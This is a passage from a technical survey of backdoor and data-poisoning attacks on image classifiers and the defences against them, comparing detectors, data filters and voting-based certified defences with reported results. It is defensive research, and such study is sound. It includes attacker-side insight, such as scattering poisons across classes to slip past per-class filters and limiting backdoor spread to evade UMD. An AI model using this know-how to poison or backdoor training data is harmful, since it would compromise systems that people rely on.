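One way to improve on Neural Cleanse is to test each class independently instead of comparing classes with one another. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) does this with a threshold that stays the same for every dataset and attack. An attacked class therefore can't escape detection just because other classes were attacked too, which is what happens in the last column of the worked example.

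Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector also gives each class its own score. They developed it because Neural Cleanse often finds patterns that the attacker never planted. In one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse found a pattern resembling an airplane, which naturally made the network predict "airplane". Lukas and Kerschbaum's detector first repairs the network, then searches for a trigger that fools the original but not the repaired version. The score is the difference between the trigger's success rates on the two networks. This should detect separate triggers if the repair removes them. A shared trigger with many targets would probably escape, because the detector looks for one pattern that sends images of every class to the same target.

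*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) addresses shared triggers by searching for a trigger for every pair of source and target classes, such as the smallest pattern that makes the classifier label birds as cats. It then tests each pattern on other classes. If the same pattern also makes the classifier label cats as deer and deer as dogs, it is probably the planted trigger, since an ordinary confusion between birds and cats wouldn't have those effects. For two class pairs $a$ and $b$, the transferability $T_{ab}$ is the share of images from $b$'s source class that the classifier assigns to $b$'s target class when the trigger found for $a$ is added.

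UMD selects a group of class pairs whose triggers transfer well within the group but poorly to pairs outside it. It then tests whether the group's triggers are unusually small, using only the remaining pairs to calculate the median and the typical deviation. CIFAR-10 has 90 class pairs, and an all-to-all attack uses ten of them, leaving 80 for comparison. The same attack targets every class, so Neural Cleanse has no unattacked target classes to compare against.

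The threshold has to rise with the number of comparisons. If $N$ pairs remain and their scores follow a normal distribution, a 5% chance of a false alarm requires a threshold of

$$\Phi^{-1}\!\left(0.95^{1/N}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With 80 pairs, this is about 3.2. A fixed threshold of 2, applied to 1,000 clean classes, would flag around 23 of them.

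Xiang and colleagues trained 20 CIFAR-10 networks for each type of attack, half with a large faint pattern and half with a small patch. The table gives the share of networks that each detector judged correctly. "Two pairs" means that two source classes each have their own target.

| Detector | Clean | One target | Two pairs | Five pairs | Eight pairs | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 60% | 55% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |
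| K-Arm | – | 100% | 90% | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| UMD | 90% | 90% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 40% of the clean networks, so its 30% detection rate for all-to-all attacks is no better than flagging networks at random. K-Arm, which also searches for small triggers, did better than its all-to-all result suggests, but Xiang and colleagues had to choose its threshold using networks they already knew to be clean or poisoned. UMD needed only 10 to 20 clean images per class, and its accuracy didn't decline as the number of targets grew. It also identified 98% of the attacked pairs in the all-to-all networks it detected, so a defender would know what to repair.

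UMD would be hard to use on ImageNet-1K, whose 1,000 classes form 999,000 pairs. The largest dataset in the tests had 43 classes, or 1,806 pairs. Xiang and colleagues report that, with a small change, UMD also detects separate triggers, but they didn't test it on a universal backdoor covering 1,000 classes.

Neural Cleanse is unlikely to find a backdoor with a single source class, such as a patch that turns only birds into dogs, because it searches for a pattern that works on every class. K-Arm can search by pairs of source and target classes. UMD looks for groups of pairs, but it also detected these single-source attacks, apparently because the backdoor partly spread to other source classes, as in Truong and colleagues' one-class attacks. An attacker who prevented this spread could make the backdoor harder for UMD to detect.

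Detecting a backdoor is also easier than identifying its target. *Model X-ray* (2024) describes a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's decision boundaries, using only the labels the network predicts. The detector can flag a poisoned network, but the paper claims that it identifies the target class only for attacks with a single target.

### When ten backdoors are easier to find than one

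In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) found that attacking more classes made detection easier. They studied semantic backdoors, which respond to a kind of picture instead of an added pattern. For example, a network might classify any picture of fruit as a horse. In their scenario, the attacker is a company that trains networks for customers, and the defender is a consumer-protection authority posing as a customer.

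The authority supplies the clean training data and specifies how to train the network. It also trains its own reference networks, some clean and some backdoored. To test the company's network, it runs the same images through all the networks and measures how much their outputs differ. The company's network is suspicious if its outputs differ too much from those of the clean references. The authority uses the backdoored references to set this threshold.

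Berta and colleagues measured accuracy with Youden's $J$, which is the share of poisoned networks detected plus the share of clean networks passed, minus 1. Random guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. The table shows the results on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks for each set of images used to compare the networks. The authority generates the "inverted" images from the suspect network to imitate possible backdoor inputs. The adversarial images are test images altered to cause errors.

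| Images used for comparison | One class attacked | All ten attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test set | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Training set | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The improvement is smaller than it looks, because with 14 clean and 14 poisoned networks, a $J$ of 0.86 means two mistakes and a $J$ of 0.79 means three. The rows also use the same networks, so they don't confirm each other independently. The results clearly show that attacking every class doesn't defeat this detector, but they are weaker evidence that it makes detection easier.

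These findings are compatible with the failures of Neural Cleanse, which compares the classes within one network and so has fewer normal classes to use as each additional class is attacked. Berta and colleagues instead compare the whole network with clean ones, and each additional backdoor can increase the difference.

SODA detects semantic backdoors by looking for unusual classes within a network. On networks trained to resist small image changes, its $J$ fell from 0.64 with one attacked class to 0.21 with ten. With only 28 networks, 0.21 is too low to distinguish from guessing. When all ten classes were attacked, the method that compares whole networks had a $J$ of 1.00 on these networks for four of the five image sets.

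Someone worried about poisoned web data usually can't get clean reference networks. The authority in Berta and colleagues' setup has the complete clean training set, and a trainer who had that could just train on it. Preparing the reference networks also takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one network, although the authority can reuse them as long as the company doesn't learn what the test is.

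## Does cleaning or partitioning the training data protect every class?

A trainer can also act before the network learns an attack, by removing suspicious images from the training set or by limiting how much a few images can influence the result. Many filters check one class at a time, so their success depends on how the attacker divides the poisoned images among the classes.

### Comparing images that share a label

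Spectral signatures, activation clustering and Deep k-NN run the training images through a network and compare their features. Spectral signatures finds the direction in feature space along which the images with one label vary most, then removes the images that lie farthest out in that direction. Activation clustering splits the images with one label into two groups and removes the smaller one. Deep k-NN finds each image's nearest neighbours, whatever their labels, and removes the image if its label differs from their most common label.

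Spectral signatures and activation clustering need enough poisons in a class to form a visible group. Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of the images labelled "dog" are poisons, and their features lie $\delta$ standard deviations from those of the clean dogs. In that direction, the variance rises from 1 to

$$1+\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta^2.$$

For the poisons to double the variance, $\delta$ must be at least $1/\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}$. If an attacker puts 500 poisons in one average ImageNet-1K class of 1,281 images, about 2 standard deviations are enough, but if the attacker spreads them over 500 classes, one in each, every poison must lie about 36 standard deviations away. The share at which a group becomes visible therefore depends on its distance. Poisons 6 standard deviations away, for example, double the variance when they make up about 3% of the class, or 37 images.

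Activation clustering can fail when a class contains too few poisons or too many. With one poison in a class, the two groups it finds will mostly reflect ordinary differences, such as those between puppies and adult dogs, and the filter will discard many clean images. If more than half the class is poisoned, the smaller group, which the filter discards, may be the clean one.

Deep k-NN is better suited to scattered poisons. A single dog picture altered to resemble a parrot has mostly birds as neighbours, so its label stands out. Hundreds of such pictures can become one another's neighbours and outvote the birds. Two tests of Bullseye Polytope fit this explanation. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used 500 poisons, a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10, and Deep k-NN reduced the attack's success rate from at least 95% to at most 20%. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have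 You Poisoned My Data?*, used a 14% budget on a fine-tuning set with 50 images per class, and Deep k-NN still let 66% of the attacks through. A 14% budget is about 70 images, so the poisons apparently outnumbered the clean images in their class. (The paper describes an attacker who can't add images, but a class of 50 couldn't have supplied 70.)

Even a large group of poisons can escape detection if its features don't stand out. Han and colleagues also tested clean-label backdoors that poisoned a tenth of the target class. Activation clustering reduced the success rate of one, Narcissus, from 91% to 4%. But success rates stayed at about 90% for three versions of Wicked Oddities, an attack that selects which images to poison.

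These tests all used attacks with a single target class. Deep k-NN might work against a universal backdoor if it used a network trained on clean data, because that network would probably place a parrot with the dog trigger among the birds. A network trained on the poisoned data might place it among the dogs, where its false "dog" label would look correct.

### Measuring the distance to each class centre

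De Gaspari and colleagues propose a filter that doesn't require the poisoned images to form a group. It uses a pretrained network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. For each image, the trainer records the mean and variance of the signals at each of these layers, then averages these values over all images with the same label to get that class's centre. If an image is closer to another class's centre than to that of its own class, the trainer removes it.

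The idea is that a ship picture altered to make the network misclassify a frog will have features like a frog's at several depths in the network. De Gaspari and colleagues tested this with ship as the target class and 30 frog pictures as the victims. The table averages their results over four network designs with frozen feature layers. It includes only attacks that succeeded without a defence, so the undefended success rate is 100%.

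| Filter | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching | Accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 8.4% | 66.1% | 47.7% | 87.4–89.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 2.9% | 55.4% | 66.0% | 64.6–85.1% |
| Class centres | 2.9% | 4.2% | 4.0% | 89.6% |

Training on clean data alone also gave an accuracy of 89.6%, so the class-centre filter caused almost no loss of accuracy. The filter worked similarly well when the pretraining images came from a different dataset. However, it needs a pretrained network, and De Gaspari and colleagues tested it only on this pair of classes.

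A single poison hardly moves the centre of a class with 1,281 images, so scattering poisons shouldn't hide them from this filter. With 1,000 classes, however, a clean image is more likely to lie closer to the centre of a similar class than to its own, so the filter may discard many clean images. It might also miss self-concealment attacks, because the poisons belong to the same class as the victim image and the filter removes images that resemble a different class.

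### Removing images with isolated gradients

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) observed that an attack may depend on only some of its poisons, and searched for the smallest set that still made an attack succeed. Gradient matching against a network trained from scratch needed only 8% of its 500 poisons, while Bullseye Polytope needed about 90% of its poisons when the feature layers were frozen.

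During training, the gradients of these effective poisons move away from those of their class and toward the gradient the attacker wants. Each poison starts from a different picture and follows a different path, so for a time its gradient resembles no other. Yang and colleagues' defence, EPIC, removes such images while training continues:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period.
2. In each class, choose a set of representative images whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the rest. Together, these make up 10% to 30% of the training set.
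3. Assign every image to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Remove the representatives that have no other image assigned to them, continue training, and repeat.

On CIFAR-10, EPIC reduced gradient matching's success rate from 45% to 1%, while accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.3%. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 86% to 1% when the feature layers were frozen and from 80% to 0% when training updated every layer. EPIC was less effective against Sleeper Agent, a backdoor attack based on gradient matching, whose success rate fell from 78.5% to 11.6%.

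Later tests confirm most of these reductions but show a greater loss of training data. When Han and colleagues trained from scratch against gradient matching, EPIC reduced the attack's success rate to between 5% and 10%, but removed about 40% of the training set. The removed images included fewer than 60 of the 500 poisons, whereas removing the same number of images at random would have caught about 200. EPIC could still weaken the attack this much if only about 40 poisons matter and it finds most of those, but it is a poor way to clean a dataset for reuse.

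Removing so many images lowers accuracy more when classes are small. In De Gaspari and colleagues' experiments, with 50 clean images per class, EPIC stopped every attack but lowered accuracy from 89.5% to between 70% and 74%, even at its mildest setting. Results on TinyImageNet conflict. Yang and colleagues found that EPIC reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 40% to 0%, but Han and colleagues found that the rate stayed at 30%. Yang and colleagues used only 10 poisoned datasets and Han and colleagues used 20, so chance may explain part of the difference.

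EPIC should find a poison more easily when it is the only one in its class, because no similar poison can be grouped with it. Two poisons with the same trigger might be assigned to each other and escape removal. No one has tested either case on a universal backdoor.

### How many verified examples does SAGE need?

Han and colleagues assume that an expert has already inspected some training images and confirmed a few as clean and a few as poisoned. Their method, SAGE, uses these as references for judging the rest. It relies on a network trained on CIFAR-100 to place images of the same class close together. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of image $i$ and reference $j$, the estimated probability that image $i$ is a poison is

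$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a poisoned reference and 0 for a clean one, and $\tau$ determines how strongly the closest references dominate. SAGE removes the image if the result is at least 0.5.

On CIFAR-10, 22 references were enough for SAGE: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons from the target class. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and removed less than 2% of the training set. Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded afterwards, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 5.1 percentage points. SAGE was less effective against the backdoors, which still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time.

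On TinyImageNet, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons and reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%, or from six successes to two in 20 trials. Han and colleagues don't give the number of references for this test.

Having clean references for every class matters. When Han and colleagues chose the references at random, SAGE wrongly removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, compared with 180 to 220 when the references were balanced across classes. Their main results put the balanced figure higher, at roughly 350 to 500 with the same attacks. At two per class, ImageNet-1K would need 2,000 clean references, which an expert could plausibly check. But each image needs careful examination, because Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels.

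The larger number of clean references also makes it harder for SAGE to flag a poison. To reach 0.5, the two poisoned references need as much total weight as all the clean ones. If the clean references are all equally similar to the image, each poisoned reference needs 10 times the weight of a clean one on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 times on ImageNet-1K. With $\tau=13$, the required gap in cosine similarity rises from 0.18 to 0.53. Han and colleagues report $\tau$ as about 13 in one comparison and 3.5 in another, and the smaller value would require larger gaps. Clean references from unrelated classes should have less weight than the equal-similarity case assumes, but the defender may still need more poisoned references or a different threshold.

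Finding those poisoned references could be the main obstacle. In a universal backdoor with two poisons per ImageNet-1K class, an expert who checks images at random will find about one poison per 640 images. Since each class has its own trigger, poisons from two classes may not represent the others. Finding at least one poison in every class would take about 430 inspections per class on average, or a third of the dataset.

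### Voting among models trained on separate parts

*Deep Partition Aggregation*, or DPA (Levine and Feizi, 2020), divides the training set into $k$ separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote, without trying to identify the poisons. A fixed rule assigns each image to a part using only that image's content, so adding or deleting one image changes only one part.

Suppose 100 models classify a parrot photograph, and 70 vote for "bird", 20 for "dog" and 10 for other classes. An attacker who inserts or deletes one training image can influence only one model. At worst, that model switches from "bird" to "dog", which reduces the 50-vote lead by two. After 25 such changes, the vote is at worst 45 to 45. DPA breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number, which is "bird" in CIFAR-10's usual order, so the prediction is safe against any 25 insertions or deletions.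 If ties went to "dog", it would be safe against only 24.

In general, if $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winning class $c$, the prediction can't change after

$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\bigl(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions. The argument doesn't depend on the origin class or training label of any poison, so the attacker gains nothing against this guarantee by spreading poisons across classes. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, one deletion and one insertion, because the altered image may move to another part. A guarantee of 25 changes therefore covers 12 altered images.

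The guarantee also applies to images with a trigger, but it means only that poisoning won't change the predictions for those images. A trigger that causes misclassification without poisoning, as some of FFCBA's noise did, would still work.

With $k$ models, the guarantee can't exceed $k/2$ changes. More parts allow a larger guarantee but leave fewer images for each model. The table shows this trade-off. Its last column gives the largest number of changes for which at least half the test images have both a correct prediction and a guarantee. The ImageNet results come from Wang and Feizi's *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) and use images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

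| Dataset | Classes | Parts | Average images per class in each part | Accuracy | Changes withstood for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 250 | 20 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 43 | 50 | 18 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 100 | 9 | 55.9% | 4 |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 3 | 427 | 35.9% | none |
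| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | 16 | 80 | 18.3% | none |

A single model reached 52.5% accuracy on the reduced ImageNet images, so splitting the data into even three parts lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Accuracy depends on the kind of image as well as the number per class, since traffic signs are much easier to learn from a few examples. Wang and Feizi suggest using no more parts than the size of the dataset divided by the number of images a model needs for acceptable accuracy.

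The guarantees cover far fewer changes than these attacks make. Altering 500 CIFAR-10 images counts as 1,000 changes, but the best CIFAR-10 guarantee in the table covers nine. The smallest universal backdoor on ImageNet-1K added 2,000 poisons. To guarantee a prediction against that many, a trainer would need to split the data into at least 4,000 parts. Each part would have about 320 images for 1,000 classes, so most classes would be missing from any given part.

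### What voting does beyond its guarantee

DPA can also weaken attacks that are too large for its guarantee to cover. Wang and Feizi added a black square to random ImageNet images and relabelled them as one target class. The table compares a single model with 16 voting models.

| Trigger size | Poisons | Success, one model | Success, 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
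| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.35% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Each part has about the same share of poisoned images as the whole dataset, but only a sixteenth as many of them. The results therefore suggest that the number of poisoned images matters as well as the share, at least for these backdoors. With 32 poisoned images in the whole dataset, each model trains on about two, which may be too few to learn a trigger that works on new images.

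A universal backdoor with two poisons per class would put about 125 poisons in each part of the training data, or about one for every eight classes. Voting among the models trained on these parts might stop the attack, but related triggers could let the models learn from poisons aimed at other classes. Wang and Feizi tested only one target class.

Training 16 models doesn't have to take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower, and total training time fell from 5.3 to 2.9 hours, but classifying the test images took up to eight times as long.

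### Larger guarantees from the same data

Later methods are meant to get more from each model's vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by letting the models' training sets overlap in a structured way. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round in which the models vote between the two leading classes. This uses information that a single vote discards, since a model that voted for "frog" may still score "bird" above "dog". Applied to an enhanced version of DPA, the method improved on the previous best guarantees by around 12% to 27%.

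Defences may not be able to improve much further. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is correct, DPA is within a constant factor of that limit when its models learn from as few examples as possible. Progress would then depend mainly on models that need fewer images per class.

Guarantees can be much larger if the attacker changes only labels, because each model can learn its features from all the images and use labels only from its own part. Levine and Feizi trained models this way on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, and guaranteed the predictions for half of the test images against 392 label flips, at 89.0% accuracy. On GTSRB, with 400 parts, the guarantee was 176 flips at 95.8% accuracy.

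DPA also assumes the worst case, that one poisoned example can change any model's vote. For label flips, Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculate how many flips each model can withstand, then find the fewest an attacker needs to overturn the result. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips withstood was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts than with 1,000. That would be useful for datasets with many classes, because each model gets a hundred times as many labels per class with ten parts. However, the main results apply to infinitely wide networks and don't cover altered images.

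### Training so that poisons have less effect

A trainer can also keep all the images and change the training process. Yang and colleagues compared how well several such methods and filters defended against gradient matching attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained each network from scratch for 40 epochs.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 min |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 2 h 25 min |
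| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 min |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 min |
| EPIC, mildest setting | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 min |
| Adversarial poisoning, middle setting | 1% | 90.7% | 2 h 2 min |
| Differentially private training | 2% | 70.3% | 16 min |

Adversarial poisoning is a form of adversarial training in which the trainer creates poisons during training and adds them to the batches, so the network learns to resist them. It was about as accurate as EPIC here, but took more than five times as long. On TinyImageNet, it stopped Bullseye Polytope but lowered accuracy from 61.8% to 53.5%. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 16 steps instead of 8, gradient matching succeeded against it 10% of the time on CIFAR-10.

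Ordinary augmentation, such as shifting and mirroring the images, takes little compute but protects only weakly against an attacker who plans for it, as in gradient matching. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2021) claims better protection from heavier augmentation, which Yang and colleagues didn't include in their comparison.

Differentially private training limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise, so no single image can have much influence, whatever its class. It also limits what the network learns from clean images. Training for 200 epochs instead of 40 raised accuracy to 80.7%, still 14 points below ordinary training. Accuracy may fall further on datasets with many small classes, because the noise is harder to overcome with fewer images per class.

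## How should attacks and defences be tested when success varies by class?

Researchers usually report an attack's success as an average over many images and classes. An attacker often wants a specific error, such as making a network classify one photo of a parrot as a dog, and the chance of causing that error can be far from the average.

### One hundred pairs of classes

Huang and colleagues tried MetaPoison on all 100 combinations of poison class and victim class in CIFAR-10. In ten of these, the two classes are the same, so the network only has to classify the victim correctly. The other 90 are real attacks. They attacked five images per combination and trained two networks per image.

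The attack worked at least some of the time for every source-target pair. Frog was the easiest source class and truck the hardest. Truck was also the least effective target class, while automobile, cat, deer, frog and horse tied for the most effective. To save computation, Huang and colleagues trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10 and used a 10% budget, which is about 500 poisons, enough to cover every training image in an average class. The results are therefore better for comparing pairs than for predicting success on the full dataset.

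Which classes are most vulnerable also depends on the attack, so a class that resists one attack may be vulnerable to another. When Aghakhani and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope on pretrained networks, truck was a much easier target class than airplane.

Huang and colleagues used frog poisons against 20 different airplane images, and the success rates varied so much that they consider the choice of victim image more important than the pair of classes. Five images per pair are too few to rank the pairs precisely, because a single image can change a pair's success rate by up to 20 percentage points.

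### Easy and hard victim images

Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 airplane images, with a 1% budget and each of the other nine classes as the target. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 combinations of image and target class. The average success rate was 78.9%, but few combinations were close to it. The attack succeeded on all eight networks in 58.7% of combinations and less than 40% of the time in 17.4%.

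They then looked for ways to predict these differences without running an attack. Their first measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of the time that clean networks classify the image correctly during training:

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{C}{MN}.$$

Here $C$ is the number of correct predictions when $M$ clean networks each classify the image after each of $N$ epochs. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks, each trained for 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. An image that the networks classify correctly from early in training onward has an EPA close to 1. If the predictions keep changing, the image probably lies near a decision boundary, and poisons can push it across more easily.

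For each source class, Xu and colleagues selected the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They attacked each image using every combination of nine target classes and eight networks, for a total of 72,000 attacks. High-EPA images were harder to attack in every class. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on high-EPA images and 93.83% on low-EPA images.

Poisoning may not explain all of this gap. Clean networks recognised one of the low-EPA images, an automobile, less than 3% of the time, so they would probably have misclassified it without poisoning. In 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and target class, the clean model already predicted the class the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues describe excluding these combinations only when they tested their other measures. If nearly all of them involve low-EPA images, they make up about a quarter of that group's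 combinations.

A smaller test avoids this problem. It compared two groups of airplane images that clean networks classified correctly with very high confidence at the end of training. The attacker wanted networks to classify these images as birds.

| Group | Average EPA | Final confidence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High EPA | 0.996 | 99.85% | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.925 | 99.99% | 90.5% |

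The more vulnerable group had slightly higher final confidence, so a defender who looked only at the finished network would not have noticed its greater vulnerability.

EPA is less useful for ordinary images than for the extremes. In a random sample of 200 airplane images, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.14, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. The correlation was stronger for Bullseye Polytope, at −0.51.

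Hard images also remained difficult to attack with a larger budget. In a test of the ten easiest and ten hardest images, raising the budget from 1% to 5% only increased the success rate on the hardest images from 64% to 73%. The success rate on the easiest images reached 70% with a budget of 0.1%.

On TinyImageNet, EPA failed to predict which images were vulnerable. For one target class, gradient matching succeeded on 66% of attempts against high-EPA images, 84% against medium-EPA images and 25% against low-EPA images, almost the opposite of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues think the networks learned too little from 500 images per class to give stable predictions. They used only eight networks to measure EPA and attacked a single source class. Chance could also explain the failure. The success rates here are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each group had only four images.

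### Which target class is easiest to reach?

An image has the same EPA for every target class, but the attack's success also depends on which class is the target. For birds, the average success rate was 60% with the hardest target class and 84% with the easiest. For ships, it ranged from 67% to 93%.

Xu and colleagues propose two measures that take the target class into account. The first, *poisoning distance*, starts with a clean network's weights $w_c$ and imagines one training step on the victim image with the label $y_{\text{adv}}$ that the attacker wants. The distance is the smallest step size that changes the prediction to that label:

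$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0: f(x_t;\,w_c-\eta g)=y_{\text{adv}}\},$$

where $f(x_t;\,w)$ is the class that a network with weights $w$ predicts for the victim image $x_t$, and $g$ is the gradient for that image with the attacker's label. A defender can calculate this from the weights alone. Finding the distances to all nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 takes about 1.3 seconds.

The second measure estimates how many poisons the attacker would need for training to settle at the weights $w_p$ reached by that step. It uses the theory of Lu and colleagues, in which the gradients of the poisons have to cancel those of the clean data. With $c$ classes and an average clean gradient $g_c$, the lower bound on the budget is

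$$\tau=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w_p,\,g_c(w_p)\rangle}{W\!\left((c-1)/e\right)},\,0\right\}.$$

Here $W(z)$ is the Lambert function, the number that gives $z$ when multiplied by its own exponential. The denominator is 0.28 for two classes (the figure given earlier for logistic regression), 1.10 for ten and 4.42 for 1,000. In this theory, a single poison can counteract more of the clean gradient when there are more classes.

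To test the measures, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest target classes for each source class. Each measure ranked the two correctly for eight of the ten source classes. Distance failed for cats and horses, and the budget bound failed for dogs and horses. The differences were often small compared with the variation between images. The bound also applies only to the weights from that one imagined step, and an attacker might succeed with fewer poisons because other weights could misclassify the same image.

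### What happens to published attacks under the same conditions?

Schwarzschild and colleagues created their benchmark because researchers had tested attacks with different networks, budgets and training methods. The benchmark uses the same randomly chosen victim and poison images for every attack. An attack can change each colour value by at most 8 steps, and the trainer randomly crops and mirrors the images. The fine-tuning tests freeze the network's feature layers, which were pretrained on images from other classes.

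| Test | Training images | Poisons | Share of training set | Share of target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fine-tuning | 2,500 | 25 | 1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 50,000 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| TinyImageNet, fine-tuning | 50,000 | 250 | 0.5% | 50% |
| TinyImageNet, from scratch | 100,000 | 250 | 0.25% | 50% |

The attacker's share of the target class is different on TinyImageNet, so it is hard to tell whether a different result there comes from the dataset or from that share.

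Two clean-label backdoors, Clean Label Backdoor and Hidden Trigger Backdoor, did especially badly in the benchmark tests, where neither succeeded more than 10% of the time. In reproductions of the original experiments, they succeeded 86% and 69% of the time, respectively. The training method explains much of the fall. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the original set-ups but trained with normalised, cropped and mirrored images, success dropped to 1% and 11%.

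Success rates also varied with the network architecture. Gradient matching succeeded on 45% of ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 25% of MobileNetV2 networks and 8% of VGG11 networks. The average, 26%, is close to the rate for MobileNetV2 but far from the other two.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also criticise earlier experiments for using fixed pairs of classes. Poison Frogs mostly used airplane victims and frog poisons, and its attack succeeded 80% of the time on that pair, compared with 92% on random pairs. Convex Polytope used frog victims and ship poisons, and its attack succeeded 83% of the time on that pair, compared with 88% on random pairs. These gaps are modest, although Schwarzschild and colleagues say that success changes dramatically with the choice of classes. With 100 trials each, the second gap could easily be due to chance. The original pairs were, if anything,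 harder than average. Random pairs are still a better test because they show whether a result holds for other classes.

A realistic poisoning budget may also vary by class. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 14 of the dog images but only 5 of the frog images. An attacker who controlled one source could therefore poison a much larger share of some classes than others.

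### Does the number or the share of poisons drive success?

Most papers describe the budget as a percentage of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether a percentage is enough by enlarging the dataset while keeping the poisoned share at 1%. In a separate test, they kept the training set at 2,500 images and added more poisons. The table combines the two tests for networks pretrained on CIFAR-100.

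| Poisons | Feature collision, 2,500 images | Feature collision, 1% share | Convex Polytope, 2,500 images | Convex Polytope, 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 100 | 59% | 23% | 38% | 19% |
| 250 | 93% | 14% | 49% | 2% |

With 2,500 training images, more poisons made both attacks more successful. When poisons were kept at 1% of the training set, adding more gave no consistent improvement, because the number of clean images grew too. The same number of poisons worked less well in a larger dataset. Neither the number of poisons nor their share alone is enough to predict success.

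The effect of dataset size also depends on the attack. In the set-ups based on the original experiments, as the training set grew from 500 to 50,000 images with the poisoning budget fixed at 1%, Clean Label Backdoor's success rose from 6% to 92%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%.

All these datasets had ten classes, so a larger dataset meant more clean images in each class. In the table, 250 poisons made up the entire target class when there were 2,500 training images, but only a tenth of it when there were 25,000. The smaller poisoned share of the target class may explain the drop in success better than the smaller share of the whole dataset. ImageNet is larger mainly because it has more classes, which lower the poisoned share of the dataset without adding clean images to the target class.

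### Tests on ImageNet and pretrained encoders

*BackdoorBench* (2024) is a larger benchmark that covers 20 backdoor attacks, 32 defences, five poisoning ratios, four networks and four datasets. It has 11,492 evaluations, about 22% of the possible combinations. The abstract doesn't list the target class as something that varies. If a benchmark uses only one target class, even thousands of evaluations can't show whether other classes are easier or harder to attack.

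Lukas and Kerschbaum included all 1,000 ImageNet classes in their tests, but each attack had one target class, chosen in advance. Their results show how defences perform on a large classifier, but they acknowledge that the study offers little insight into whether some target classes are easier to poison than others.

They also tested CLIP, whose image encoder converts pictures into features that a classifier can use. They fine-tuned OpenAI's pretrained model on poisoned data. With 1% of the clean data, their repair method couldn't remove most of the backdoors without lowering accuracy by more than two percentage points. Removing them completely sometimes lowered it by up to eight points. Their detector could still reliably recognise the poisoned models. A defender might therefore know that a CLIP model has a backdoor without having enough trusted data to repair it.

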